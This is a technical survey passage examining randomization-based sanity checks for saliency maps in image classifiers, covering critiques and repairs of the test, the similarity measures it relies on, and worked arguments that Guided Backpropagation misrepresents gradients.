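Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images in the original tests made trained and randomized networks likely to produce similar maps. An MNIST image shows one digit on an empty background. A network with random weights has little else to respond to, so a correct map of it could highlight the digit. A correct map of the trained network would also highlight the digit, and the two maps would match even if the saliency method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, whose photographs also tend to show one centred object.

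They express this as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It has four variables: the task, the image, the choice between a trained and a random network, and the saliency map. The image and the network both affect the map. The task affects the network, because the trained network learned that task, and it also affects the image, because the experimenter takes test images from the same task. This creates a second route between network and map, which runs from the network back to the task, on to the image and from there to the map. Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding. Their remedy is to compare the maps task by task and average over the tasks from which the image could have come:

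Λ(x) = Σₜ ( S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ) · P(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The original test is the special case where t is always a natural task, such as recognizing digits.

"Confounding" is not quite the right word, because Adebayo and colleagues gave both networks the same image, which already rules out confounding through the image. But a simpler objection is sound. Training can affect the map on one task and not on another, so finding no effect on MNIST doesn't show that there is none elsewhere.

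Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network has to treat the picture differently than a random network does. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. On whole digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's.

In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the added shape and another to classify the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy on test images. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

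The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other came from a group that included baboon. The correct label was always the class from the first group. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network's maps marked only the espresso, while the maps of a random ResNet-18 and of the pretrained network without fine-tuning marked both photographs. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both showed this pattern.

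Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation. They still accept the test's underlying principle, that a method that doesn't depend on the network is useless for debugging, but they think a carefully designed test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between existing methods.

### What a pass on these tasks leaves open

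These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network, a claim the erratum by Adebayo and colleagues had also dropped. They probably don't show that the method depends on the later layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks and never randomized the later layers alone. The comparison with the pretrained ResNet-18 comes closest to showing this, since both networks share a starting point, but fine-tuning can change every layer.

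A small example shows how a method could pass without using the later layers properly. Suppose the input has one digit pixel and one shape pixel, both equal to 1. A network that has learned to name shapes might have two hidden units with input weights (0, 1) and (0, 2), which ignore the digit. Its output weights might be (3, −1) for "rectangle" and (−3, 1) for "circle". A random network might have hidden units with weights (1, 1) and (2, −1) and output weights (2, 1).

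| Network and logit | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shape network, "rectangle" | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Shape network, "circle" | (0, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Random network | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

Guided Backpropagation passes the randomization test because it marks only the shape for the trained network and mainly the digit for the random one. The difference comes entirely from the first layer, which no longer responds to the digit after training. In the trained network, the method gives the shape a positive score for both answers, although the shape pixel raises one logit and lowers the other.

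The experiments in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) show that a saliency method can find a planted cue and still be insensitive to the weights that separate the classes, although the two results come from different networks. To plant the cue, the researchers put every bird in front of the same sky and every dog in front of the same bamboo forest, then trained a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. It learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort empty scenes of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. The researchers then compared each method's maps with a mask that put all the relevance on the background. Guided Backpropagation had an SSIM of 0.58 with this mask and the plain gradient 0.62, while random noise scored close to zero. But the Guided Backpropagation maps for VGG-16 hardly changed when the researchers re-initialized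 its higher layers, starting from the top.

Results on designed tasks don't always favour the methods, either. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark; in the second, half of all pictures had it; and in the third, none did. The first network clearly used the watermark, because its area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. But five attribution methods, including DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients and two forms of relevance propagation, gave the watermark almost equal importance in all three networks. Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while the training data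 explained at most 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps follow conspicuous structures in the picture, much as an edge filter does, but their results allow a milder reading. The network trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.85 on pictures in which mostly dogs had a watermark. The watermark therefore affected the network's output, and a map that highlights it is not wrong about the function the network computes. They also dropped the signs of all attribution scores, which would hide the difference between a network in which the watermark counts toward "dog" and one in which it favors no particular class. The study does show that an unsigned map can fail to distinguish a network that learned a shortcut from one that didn't.

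A saliency map's resemblance to an edge drawing is weak evidence by itself that the method ignores the model's parameters. *SEAMS*, a method that searches for a set of pixels sufficient for the network, also produces maps that look like edge drawings. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), fully randomizing the network changed these maps greatly on 100 ImageNet pictures. The regions selected before and after had an overlap of only 0.042, where 1 means identical regions. Like Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, this comparison involves all layers at once.

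### Methods that fail one test and do well on another

Binder and colleagues start from a conflict between an occlusion test and the randomization test. In the occlusion test, they used each saliency map to find the 30 patches of a photograph with the highest average scores, replaced these one by one with patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the network's softmax score fell. A faster fall means the map found pixels that mattered more. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. When they randomized the networks from the top, the order reversed, and the methods that did best in the occlusion test had the maps that changed least.

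*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the scores of such occlusion tests depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the true class.

Even if we accept the occlusion result, a map that ignores the later layers could also produce it, because blurring the only object in a photograph lowers the score of its class. To show that the map explains the class, one would have to use the map for a wrong class as a control and find that the control does worse.

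Occlusion tests that use only the order of the patches also miss sign errors. In the three-unit network with input (3, 2), Guided Backpropagation gives the map (2, 1) for class A, whose logit is 4. Setting the first input to zero lowers the logit to −2, while setting the second to zero raises it to 6, so the second input's positive score is wrong. An occlusion test that removes the top-scored input first would still rate the map as perfect, because removing that input produces the largest possible fall in the logit.

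The conflict is still a good reason to examine the randomization test. Binder and colleagues give three explanations for the conflict, one about how researchers measure similarity and two about what randomization does to a network.

### Noise lowers every similarity score

For two maps, SSIM multiplies a term for brightness by a term for pattern in each small window:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c) · (2σ₁₂ + d) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

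Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two maps' average scores in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c and d are small constants that keep the denominators away from zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed averages and variances and nonnegative covariance, the similarity score is lowest when the covariance is zero. A program that fills every map with fresh random numbers reaches this minimum without using the network.

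Noise also lowers the similarity score of maps that contain real information. Suppose that the maps of the trained and the randomized network have the same average, a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.6. Ignoring the constants, their SSIM is 1.2/2 = 0.6. Adding independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map leaves the covariance at 0.6 but raises each variance to 4, so the SSIM falls to 1.2/8 = 0.15. The noisy maps appear to depend far more on the weights, although the signal they share is unchanged.

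Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that their statistics resemble those of noise. Gradient times input inherits this noise, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad inherit less of it because they average gradients. Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation produce much cleaner maps. The gradient's better results in the randomization test may therefore come partly from its noise.

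Changing the measure doesn't help, because Binder and colleagues prove similar results in a supplement for rank correlation and for the squared difference between maps. For normalized maps with an average of zero, the expected squared difference is 2 when the maps are unrelated. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value, as we would expect of very noisy maps.

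They also criticize the common practice of dividing each map by its largest score before comparing maps. This makes the result depend on a single pixel, and the largest of many random values is unstable. They divide by the root of the average squared score instead, which keeps zero as the value that means "no contribution".

### What randomization leaves in place

The second explanation concerns strongly active units below the randomized layers. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives input from nₗ strongly active units and nₛ weakly active ones, and every strong activation is at least K times as large as every weak one. All weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Given that the strong units contribute a positive total, the probability that the weak units contribute at least as much is at most

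½ − (1/π) · arctan( K / √(nₛ/nₗ) )

With K = 5 and equal numbers of strong and weak units, the probability is about 6%. It rises to about 17% when weak units outnumber strong ones nine to one. Strong activations therefore still usually dominate after randomization. Binder and colleagues also obtained low probabilities when they used activation statistics from their three trained networks.

They connect this to the maps by proving a property of gradient times input, Shapley values and the alpha-beta form of relevance propagation. If two inputs feed only into the same unit and both contribute positively to it, the one with the larger contribution gets the larger score. So if a hat strongly activates the last trained layer, a correct map will probably show the hat whether the layers above are trained or random. The proof covers a single unit, and only example maps support extending it to whole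 networks. The proof also doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, although Binder and colleagues observe the same persistence in its maps.

Persistence explains why a region stays prominent after randomization, but not why it should keep its sign. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the region should count for the class in about half of the random networks and against it in the rest. Binder and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the problem is worst for maps without signs. As expected, Integrated Gradients keeps the outline but loses the signs. Persistence can explain at most part of the result for methods that keep both.

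The third explanation applies to networks with skip connections, which carry the output of one layer past the next few layers and add it back in later. Randomizing a layer in such a network may change little. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolutional layer in the last block of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated, and the relevance map stayed nearly the same. The map changed little because the part that came through the skip connection didn't change, and the part that came through the random weights changed a lot but was smaller. They could see this because relevance propagation can separate the two routes.

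In general, they approximate such a network as a sum of two parts, only one of which contains the random weights θ:

f(x; θ) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

Suppose a model f is the sum of two parts, and a test randomizes the parameters of only one. If an attribution method is linear, its map of f is the sum of its maps of the two parts, so the map of the unrandomized part has to remain. For example, if f = 3a + wb, randomizing w leaves the contribution of a at 3a, and a method that reported any other contribution for a would be wrong.

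This is a convincing argument against demanding large changes when someone randomizes one layer inside a residual block. It doesn't apply to VGG-16, which has no skip connections, or to the layer that computes the logits, which no skip connection bypasses.

Binder and colleagues suggest measuring changes only in features that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both corrections depend on the network's design, so they would make the test less simple. Binder and colleagues also ask what practical purpose a test on a random network serves, since nobody would use such a network. One answer is in the debugging study by Adebayo and colleagues, who treat accidentally re-initialized weights as a software bug that an explanation might help find.

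Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check, because changing the weights should change the predictions and therefore the maps, but they reject using it to rank methods. An earlier version of their paper rejected only comparisons between two methods that both pass. The published version dropped that limit, but their arguments support the earlier wording better, since a method whose maps do not change fails the test they accept.

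### Averaging out the noise

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Two of the researchers had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues. Their first version, Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for "model parameter randomisation test"), computes each map for N slightly noisy copies of the picture and averages the results before comparing them:

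smooth score = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ e(x + ηᵢ), (1/N) Σᵢ ê(x + ηᵢ) )

Here e is the map from the trained network, ê is the map from the randomized one, ηᵢ is the noise added to copy i, and ρ is a similarity measure (SSIM in their case). In the example with a covariance of 0.6, averaging 50 copies would reduce the noise variance from 3 to 0.06 if the noise in the maps is independent across copies. The similarity would then rise from 0.15 to 0.57, close to the 0.6 of the clean maps.

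The researchers tested seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet images. They used 50 copies because using more, up to 300, changed the results little. As predicted, the similarity scores of the gradient-based methods rose strongly, while those of Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule barely changed. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

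Noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. But Hedström and colleagues randomized the networks from the input upwards in this experiment, so we don't know how much of the gap in the original, top-down test was due to noise. Averaging over noisy copies is also what SmoothGrad does, so the repaired test evaluates a smoothed version of each method instead of the method people use. The researchers acknowledge that noisiness may be a real property of a method, in which case one shouldn't remove it before judging the method.

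Some of the noise may also come from the network rather than the method. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLU and max-pooling with smoother functions and found that this can make explanations more reliable, measured by how well they predict the effect of changes to the input.

### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The second repair, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

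efficient score = ( ξ(ê) − ξ(e) ) / ξ(e)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram. The software sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins by size, and pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i:

ξ(e) = − Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

If 90% of the pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33 with natural logarithms. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the efficient score is about 3.3. The idea is that a random network gives nearly arbitrary predictions, so a faithful map of that network should look more disordered than a map of the trained one.

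Hedström and colleagues ran this version on ten methods and a control that assigned random scores. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and the small network LeNet on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original result. No method ranked first in every setting. The random control ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings it still ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of relevance propagation.

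The formula has a serious limitation because its histogram ignores where the scores are. If randomization moved every score to a different pixel, so that the map marked the sofa instead of the dog, the entropy would stay the same and the efficient score would be zero. Squaring all the scores of a non-negative map would keep every pixel in the same rank but could change the entropy considerably. The efficient score therefore doesn't measure whether a map depends on the weights in the sense that the original test did. Guided Backpropagation's higher ranking under this score shows that rankings depend on the measure, but it doesn't show that the method uses the later layers.

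Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each one gave stable results after small disturbances to the input or the weights and different results after large ones. They combined these checks into a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each of 16 combinations of data, network and group of methods. Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine and Smooth MPRT in the other seven, so the original test never came first. But the margins were often smaller than the variation between runs, all three tests scored between 0.52 and 0.74, and even a very stable test can measure the wrong thing.

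### Starting from the input instead of the output

Binder and colleagues had suggested randomizing the layers bottom-up, starting from the input, because this destroys the strong activations that would otherwise persist. Hedström and colleagues compared this with the top-down order on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as the first layer in the sequence was random. Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule seemed almost unaffected by the weights in the top-down order, but their maps changed much more in the bottom-up order, and the differences between methods became smaller.

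Hedström and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the bottom-up order, since it disturbs the network's internal processing more thoroughly. But the result supports the top-down order if the goal is to test whether a map explains a class decision. Both orders ruin the predictions at the first step, but the maps respond mainly when the early layers change, as we would expect of methods that depend on the early layers and hardly on the later ones. The bottom-up order gives such methods a better score because it starts with the weights they use.

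Every method passes the yes-or-no test because every map changed to some degree. This shows that each method is sensitive to some of the network's weights, but not which ones.

### A cosine of 0.96 between maps with little in common

Similarity measures can also make a sensitive method look insensitive. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small transformer for medical images that computes evidence for each class in each of 196 patches and uses this evidence to produce its own saliency map. Angelakis compared this map and several others before and after full randomization, using four images from each of seven datasets. The other methods included RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, and gradient attention rollout, which combines the attention matrices with gradients.

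| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The network's own map hardly changed when measured by cosine similarity, but it changed almost completely when measured by the overlap of the most important patches. That overlap was close to the level expected by chance, since two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top patches.

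Angelakis attributes the high cosine to the fact that the map is smooth and has no negative scores. A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. If two unrelated maps have the same average score m and the same standard deviation s, their cosine is roughly

1 / ( 1 + (s/m)² )

If the scores in two unrelated maps vary around their average by 20%, the maps have a cosine similarity of 0.96, because both are mostly the same flat background. Even maps filled with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Subtracting the average from each map first would remove the effect.

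The choice of measure also changes the order of the methods: of the four, Integrated Gradients responded most to the weights by cosine but least by overlap. Angelakis describes it as the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, which the overlap figures contradict. With only 28 pictures, the smaller differences in the table may be accidental, but the contrast between a cosine of 0.963 and an overlap at chance level is too large to be. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP shows a similar contrast between edge histograms and rank correlation, for the same reason as LIME.

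### Which verdicts the objections weaken

The noise objection makes the rankings less reliable and a pass weaker evidence, but it can't explain a map that stays the same after randomization, because independent noise makes two maps less alike. The efficient score changes the order of the methods but gives no evidence that Guided Backpropagation or the z-plus rule responds to the later layers.

A flat background could in principle inflate the cosine and undermine a failing verdict, but it is not a plausible explanation for the cosines that Sixt and colleagues used to show that the z-plus rule converges. Their median for the six-layer network was above 0.999999. By the formula above, unrelated scores would reach that value only if they varied around their average by about a tenth of one percent. Their class-swap test, which used SSIM instead, supports the same conclusion.

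The objection about single objects weakens the overly broad part of the verdict on Guided Backpropagation, the claim that its maps depend on no weights at all. It also applies, less strongly, to class-swap tests. If a picture contains only a dog, the logits for "spaniel" and "Persian cat" may depend on the same pixels, one positively and the other negatively, so correct maps that omit signs could look alike.

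Persistent activations and skip connections weaken the case against a method whose maps are only moderately similar before and after randomization. They defend methods whose unsigned maps keep an outline well, as they do any linear method tested on one layer inside a residual block. They are a much weaker defence of a method whose map stays practically identical when only the last layer is randomized. Suppose the last hidden layer has many units with activations aᵢ, which contribute aᵢvᵢ to a logit with trained weights vᵢ and aᵢwᵢ with random weights wᵢ. Although the activations are exactly the same in both cases, the cosine between the two lists of contributions should be near 0 with signs and at most about √(2/π), or 0.80, without signs.

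Sixt and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps on VGG-16 didn't change at all after they randomized the last layer. The maps had therefore lost a difference that was still present one layer below the logits. A correct map could lose that difference only if all the units in that layer depended on the pixels in the same way. They don't, since the plain gradient maps for different logits of VGG-16 differ greatly.

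Researchers still use the test both to compare methods and as a yes-or-no check. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the critique by Binder and colleagues but still uses the test, alongside other measurements, to compare the relative sensitivity of its methods. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist includes the result of at least one randomization check. Under its rule, a method that is largely insensitive to the weights should not be the only support for strong claims about how a particular model reasons. The objections mostly don't affect this yes-or-no use, but the checklist would be stricter if experimenters also had to report which layers they randomized.

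## When insensitivity proves error and when it shows a different question

To show that an insensitive saliency map is wrong, rather than a correct measurement of something else, we need to know what it is supposed to measure. There are good arguments that different saliency methods measure different things.

### The best case for different questions

The most general argument comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the network near one input by a weighted sum. Each method picks the weighted sum g that has the smallest average mismatch with the network f:

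g* = the g that minimizes E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

Here x is the input, ξ is a random disturbance of it, ℓ measures the mismatch, and E is the average over all disturbances. The methods differ in how they disturb the input and in whether they compare gradients or outputs.

| Method | Disturbance | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Add noise of a fixed size | Gradients |
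| C-LIME | Add noise of a fixed size | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Multiply the input by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Set random groups of features to zero | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Set one random feature to zero | Outputs |

For the function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient and Integrated Gradients give different answers, and both are right. The gradient is 0, which is the best slope for the flat stretch around the input. Integrated Gradients fits a single rate to the change in output as the input is scaled by a factor from 0 to 1. The output rises at a rate of 2 per unit of this factor over the first half of the range and then stays flat, so the best fit is the average rate, 1.

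Han and colleagues call their main result a no-free-lunch theorem. Even the best possible weighted sum has some largest error over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. They show the practical effect with a network trained to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 health and economic figures, testing how well each method identified unimportant features. When they set the lowest-ranked features to zero, the methods that scale or remove features did best, including Integrated Gradients and LIME. When they added noise to those features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

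The theorem doesn't explain every harmless disagreement. If the function is itself a weighted sum, such as 3a + b, then d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Yet at a = 1 and b = 5, the gradient is (3, 1) and gradient times input is (3, 5). Han and colleagues attribute this difference to the second method treating the approximation as a function of the scaling factor, not of the features. They propose that a good method should recover the function's own weights whenever the function is simple enough, and gradient times input fails this standard on continuous data. But the standard assumes that the user wants to know about sensitivity. A user who wants to know how much of the output of 8 came from b needs the value of 5 that gradient times input gives.

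Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM fall outside this framework. Han and colleagues exclude some of them as independent of the model, and others because they can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. "Independent of the model" is too strong for Guided Backpropagation, which depends on the early layers, and for Grad-CAM, which passed the randomization tests. A method can fall outside the framework without being in error. LRP-z, for example, is excluded but equals gradient times input in many ReLU networks.

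The exclusion does mean that nobody can defend Guided Backpropagation just by saying it describes a different neighbourhood. In the three-unit network from the discussion of that method, the logit for class A is exactly 2x₁ − x₂ whenever both inputs are positive. The second input therefore has a negative weight in every neighbourhood of positive inputs, but the Guided Backpropagation map, (2, 1), gives it a positive one.

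### Credit for a feature that the model doesn't use

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates. To compute them, we reveal the features of an input one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average over all possible orders. The expected output depends on how we fill in the features that are still hidden. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the features already revealed, while the observational version uses values that usually occur together with the revealed ones.

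Suppose f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation 0.8. At the input (1, 1), the interventional values are (1, 0), because the model doesn't use x₂. In the observational version, revealing x₂ first raises the expected output to 0.8, and revealing x₁ then adds 0.2. If x₁ is revealed first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives (0.6, 0.4).

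Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index received no credit from the interventional values but some from the observational ones, because it correlates with features the model uses.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. In one experiment, hypothetical loan applicants set the features with the highest Shapley values to the average, one at a time, to lower a model's prediction of their default risk. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional values, because observational values can give credit to features the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect. Another experiment used measurements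 of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational values recovered more of the 40 genes, because the model had picked only a few genes from each correlated group.

The gene example supports the observational values less strongly than it first seems, because a model that itself spread its weights over correlated genes worked about as well with the interventional values, and fitting it took seconds instead of six hours. The study also covers only Shapley values and linear models. Still, it shows that a map can credit an unused feature without being wrong, because the credit may reflect the information that feature carries about the likely output.

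The observational values still depend on the model. Replacing f = x₁ with f = 3x₁ triples them to (1.8, 1.2), and replacing it with f = −x₁ changes their sign. The size-only map also credited a feature that 8a doesn't use, but that map stayed the same when the function changed from 3a + b to 8a.

Researchers don't agree on whether such cases count as disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, first requires two explanations to describe the same model behaviour and the same kind of influence. It then counts as disagreement any difference that comes from how they treat hidden features. The two kinds of Shapley value disagree by this definition, although Chen and colleagues consider each correct for its own purpose. Whether each map is right about its own quantity matters more than what we call the difference.

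### From an unchanged map to an error

Suppose somebody presents a saliency map as showing a quantity Q that has one value for each feature, such as the gradient. If Q differs between two classes of a network but the map doesn't, the map is wrong about Q for at least one of the classes. The same argument applies to one class in two different networks.

Most maps change a little, so we need a version of the argument that allows for this. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the correct values in the two cases, M₁ and M₂ the maps, and ‖ ‖ the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The direct route from Q₁ to Q₂ can't be longer than the detour through the two maps:

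‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ ≤ ‖Q₁ − M₁‖ + ‖M₁ − M₂‖ + ‖M₂ − Q₂‖

The first and last terms on the right are the errors of the two maps. Their sum is at least the change in Q minus the change in the map, so the larger of them is at least half of that:

larger error ≥ ½ · ( change in Q − change in map )

The next table applies this to the three-unit network, with the gradient as Q.

| | Class A | Class B | Change between classes |
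|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Q) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | 4.24 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.41 |
| Actual error | 2 | 2 | |

The bound is half of 4.24 − 1.41, so at least one of the maps must be off by 1.41 or more. In fact both are off by 2.

Software usually rescales a map before drawing it, so arguably only the map's direction matters. The same inequality also holds for angles. The two gradients are 143° apart and the two maps are 37° apart, so at least one map must point at least 53° away from its gradient. Here, both are off by exactly 53°. Anyone who starts from cosines or correlations should convert them to angles first, because the inequality doesn't hold for the scores themselves.

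To use the bound, we need to know how far Q moved, which we can sometimes find out without knowing Q. If the map is supposed to show contributions that add up to the logit, the contributions to two different logits must differ in total by at least the difference between the logits. In the three-unit network the logits are 4 and 1, so the correct contributions differ by at least 3 in total. The Guided Backpropagation maps differ by only 2 in total, so at least one of them is off by at least 0.5 in total, whatever the correct contributions are.

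We can also apply the inequality to two methods that explain the same prediction. Let M and N be their maps, and Q and R the quantities they are supposed to report:

error of M + error of N ≥ ‖M − N‖ − ‖Q − R‖

If both methods are meant to measure the same quantity, any disagreement between them is error. If they are meant to measure different quantities, only the disagreement beyond the difference between those quantities must be error. For 3a + b at (1, 5), the gradient and gradient times input are 4 apart, and so are sensitivity and contribution, the quantities they are meant to measure. That difference accounts for all of the disagreement, so the disagreement is not evidence against either map.

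### Which of the two maps is wrong

The bound applies to the larger of the two errors, but we can't tell from it which map has that error. This matters when we compare a trained network with a random one. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0) for the trained network and (0, 3) for the random one, and a method gives the map (3, 0) for both. The map is correct for the trained network, and the whole error of 4.24 is in the map for the random network, which nobody uses.

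The trained network's map would then be correct by luck, since the method produced the same map for a network in which the other feature mattered. This is a good reason not to trust the method on the next network, but it doesn't prove that the trained network's map is wrong. Yona and Greenfeld pointed out another weakness in the comparison, which is that a trained and a random network may both respond to the only object in the picture. In that case Q may hardly change, and an unchanged map would not be evidence of error.

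A class-swap test is stronger because both maps describe the trained network and the same input, so the error must be in a map that a user could ask for. The conclusion gets stronger with more classes. If a method gives the same map for all 1,000 ImageNet logits, and the correct maps are all at least a distance D apart, at most one of the 1,000 maps can have an error smaller than D/2.

This also applies to the nearly identical z-plus maps that Sixt and colleagues obtained for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The two maps barely differ, so at least one is wrong by about half the distance between the correct maps, or more. We still have to show that the correct maps differ. The logits for two breeds of terrier may depend on nearly the same pixels in nearly the same way, and similar maps would then be correct. For sensitivity, we can check this with the gradient because it is the quantity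 in question, and on VGG-16 it differs greatly between randomly chosen logits.

Looking only at the map for the predicted class, as most people do, does not avoid the error, because adding a constant to a logit can change the predicted class without changing any gradient. In the three-unit network, adding 4 to the logit for class B raises it from 1 to 5 and makes B the prediction. The gradient for B is still (−1, 2) and its Guided Backpropagation map is still (1, 2), so if the map was wrong before the change, it is still wrong afterward.

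### Whether another question can rescue the map

The argument so far shows that Guided Backpropagation misrepresents the gradient. A defender can accept this and say that the map was never meant to represent the gradient. Whether this defense works depends on what the map is meant to represent instead.

The easiest change is to drop the gradient's signs. In the three-unit network, the unsigned gradient is (2, 1) for class A and (1, 2) for class B, which matches the Guided Backpropagation maps. A third class shows that this match is a coincidence. Class C has output weights (−1, 1, 1), while class B has (−2, 1, 1). The gradient for C is (0, 2), so the first input has no effect on its logit. Guided Backpropagation gives (1, 2) for both classes because its map is the same whether the first weight is −1 or −2. Since the unsigned gradient differs by 1 between B and C but the map doesn't change,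 the map must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The actual error is 1, for class C.

A better candidate is the question of which parts of the picture activate the early layers. The correct answer doesn't depend on the class or the later weights, so a map that ignores them isn't wrong to do so. But the map must not vary with the class either. The inequality also implies that a map that changes more than Q does must contain an error. In the three-unit network, we can use the total output of the hidden units, whose gradient at (3, 2) is (2, 2) for every class. The Guided Backpropagation map changes by 1.41 between A and B, so at least one of the two maps must be off by 0.71 or more. Both are off by 1.

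The early-layer interpretation should fit Guided Backpropagation better in a large network such as VGG-16, where randomizing the last layer left the map unchanged. This result makes it plausible that the map shows which parts of the picture excite the early layers, but doesn't show that the map is accurate. One could test its accuracy by covering parts of the picture and checking how well the map predicts the drop in early-layer activity, much as Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square to measure the drop in a single feature map. The drop in the class score would not test this, because a region can excite the early layers without affecting the class.

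Adebayo and colleagues consider a defence that goes further, in which a map that ignored all the weights might still show something about the preferences built into a network's architecture. An architecture favours some patterns even before training. For example, researchers have taken networks with random weights, trained them on a single picture, and used them to remove noise or fill in missing parts. Adebayo and colleagues would accept such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

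That condition is reasonable, but Guided Backpropagation doesn't meet the description. Its map changes when the early weights change, even though the architecture stays the same. Averaging maps over many random sets of weights would better show what the architecture favours, because no single set could affect the result much. Knowing what the architecture favours also wouldn't help anyone debug a trained network.

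Sixt and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the later layers may do little harm. Other researchers had used the z-plus rule to find evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues suggest that local, low-level features are enough for this. These features predict the disease, and the scans contain little conflicting evidence because the disease affects the whole brain.

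This defence applies to a particular use and depends on medical facts that the map can't confirm. If the disease affects the whole brain, almost any map of brain tissue will highlight affected tissue, so a plausible map is weak evidence that the method works. The defence also doesn't apply when a doctor wants to know why the network called one patient healthy. If the maps for "healthy" and "diseased" are nearly the same, they can show where the early layers found structure, but not which structure supported which diagnosis.

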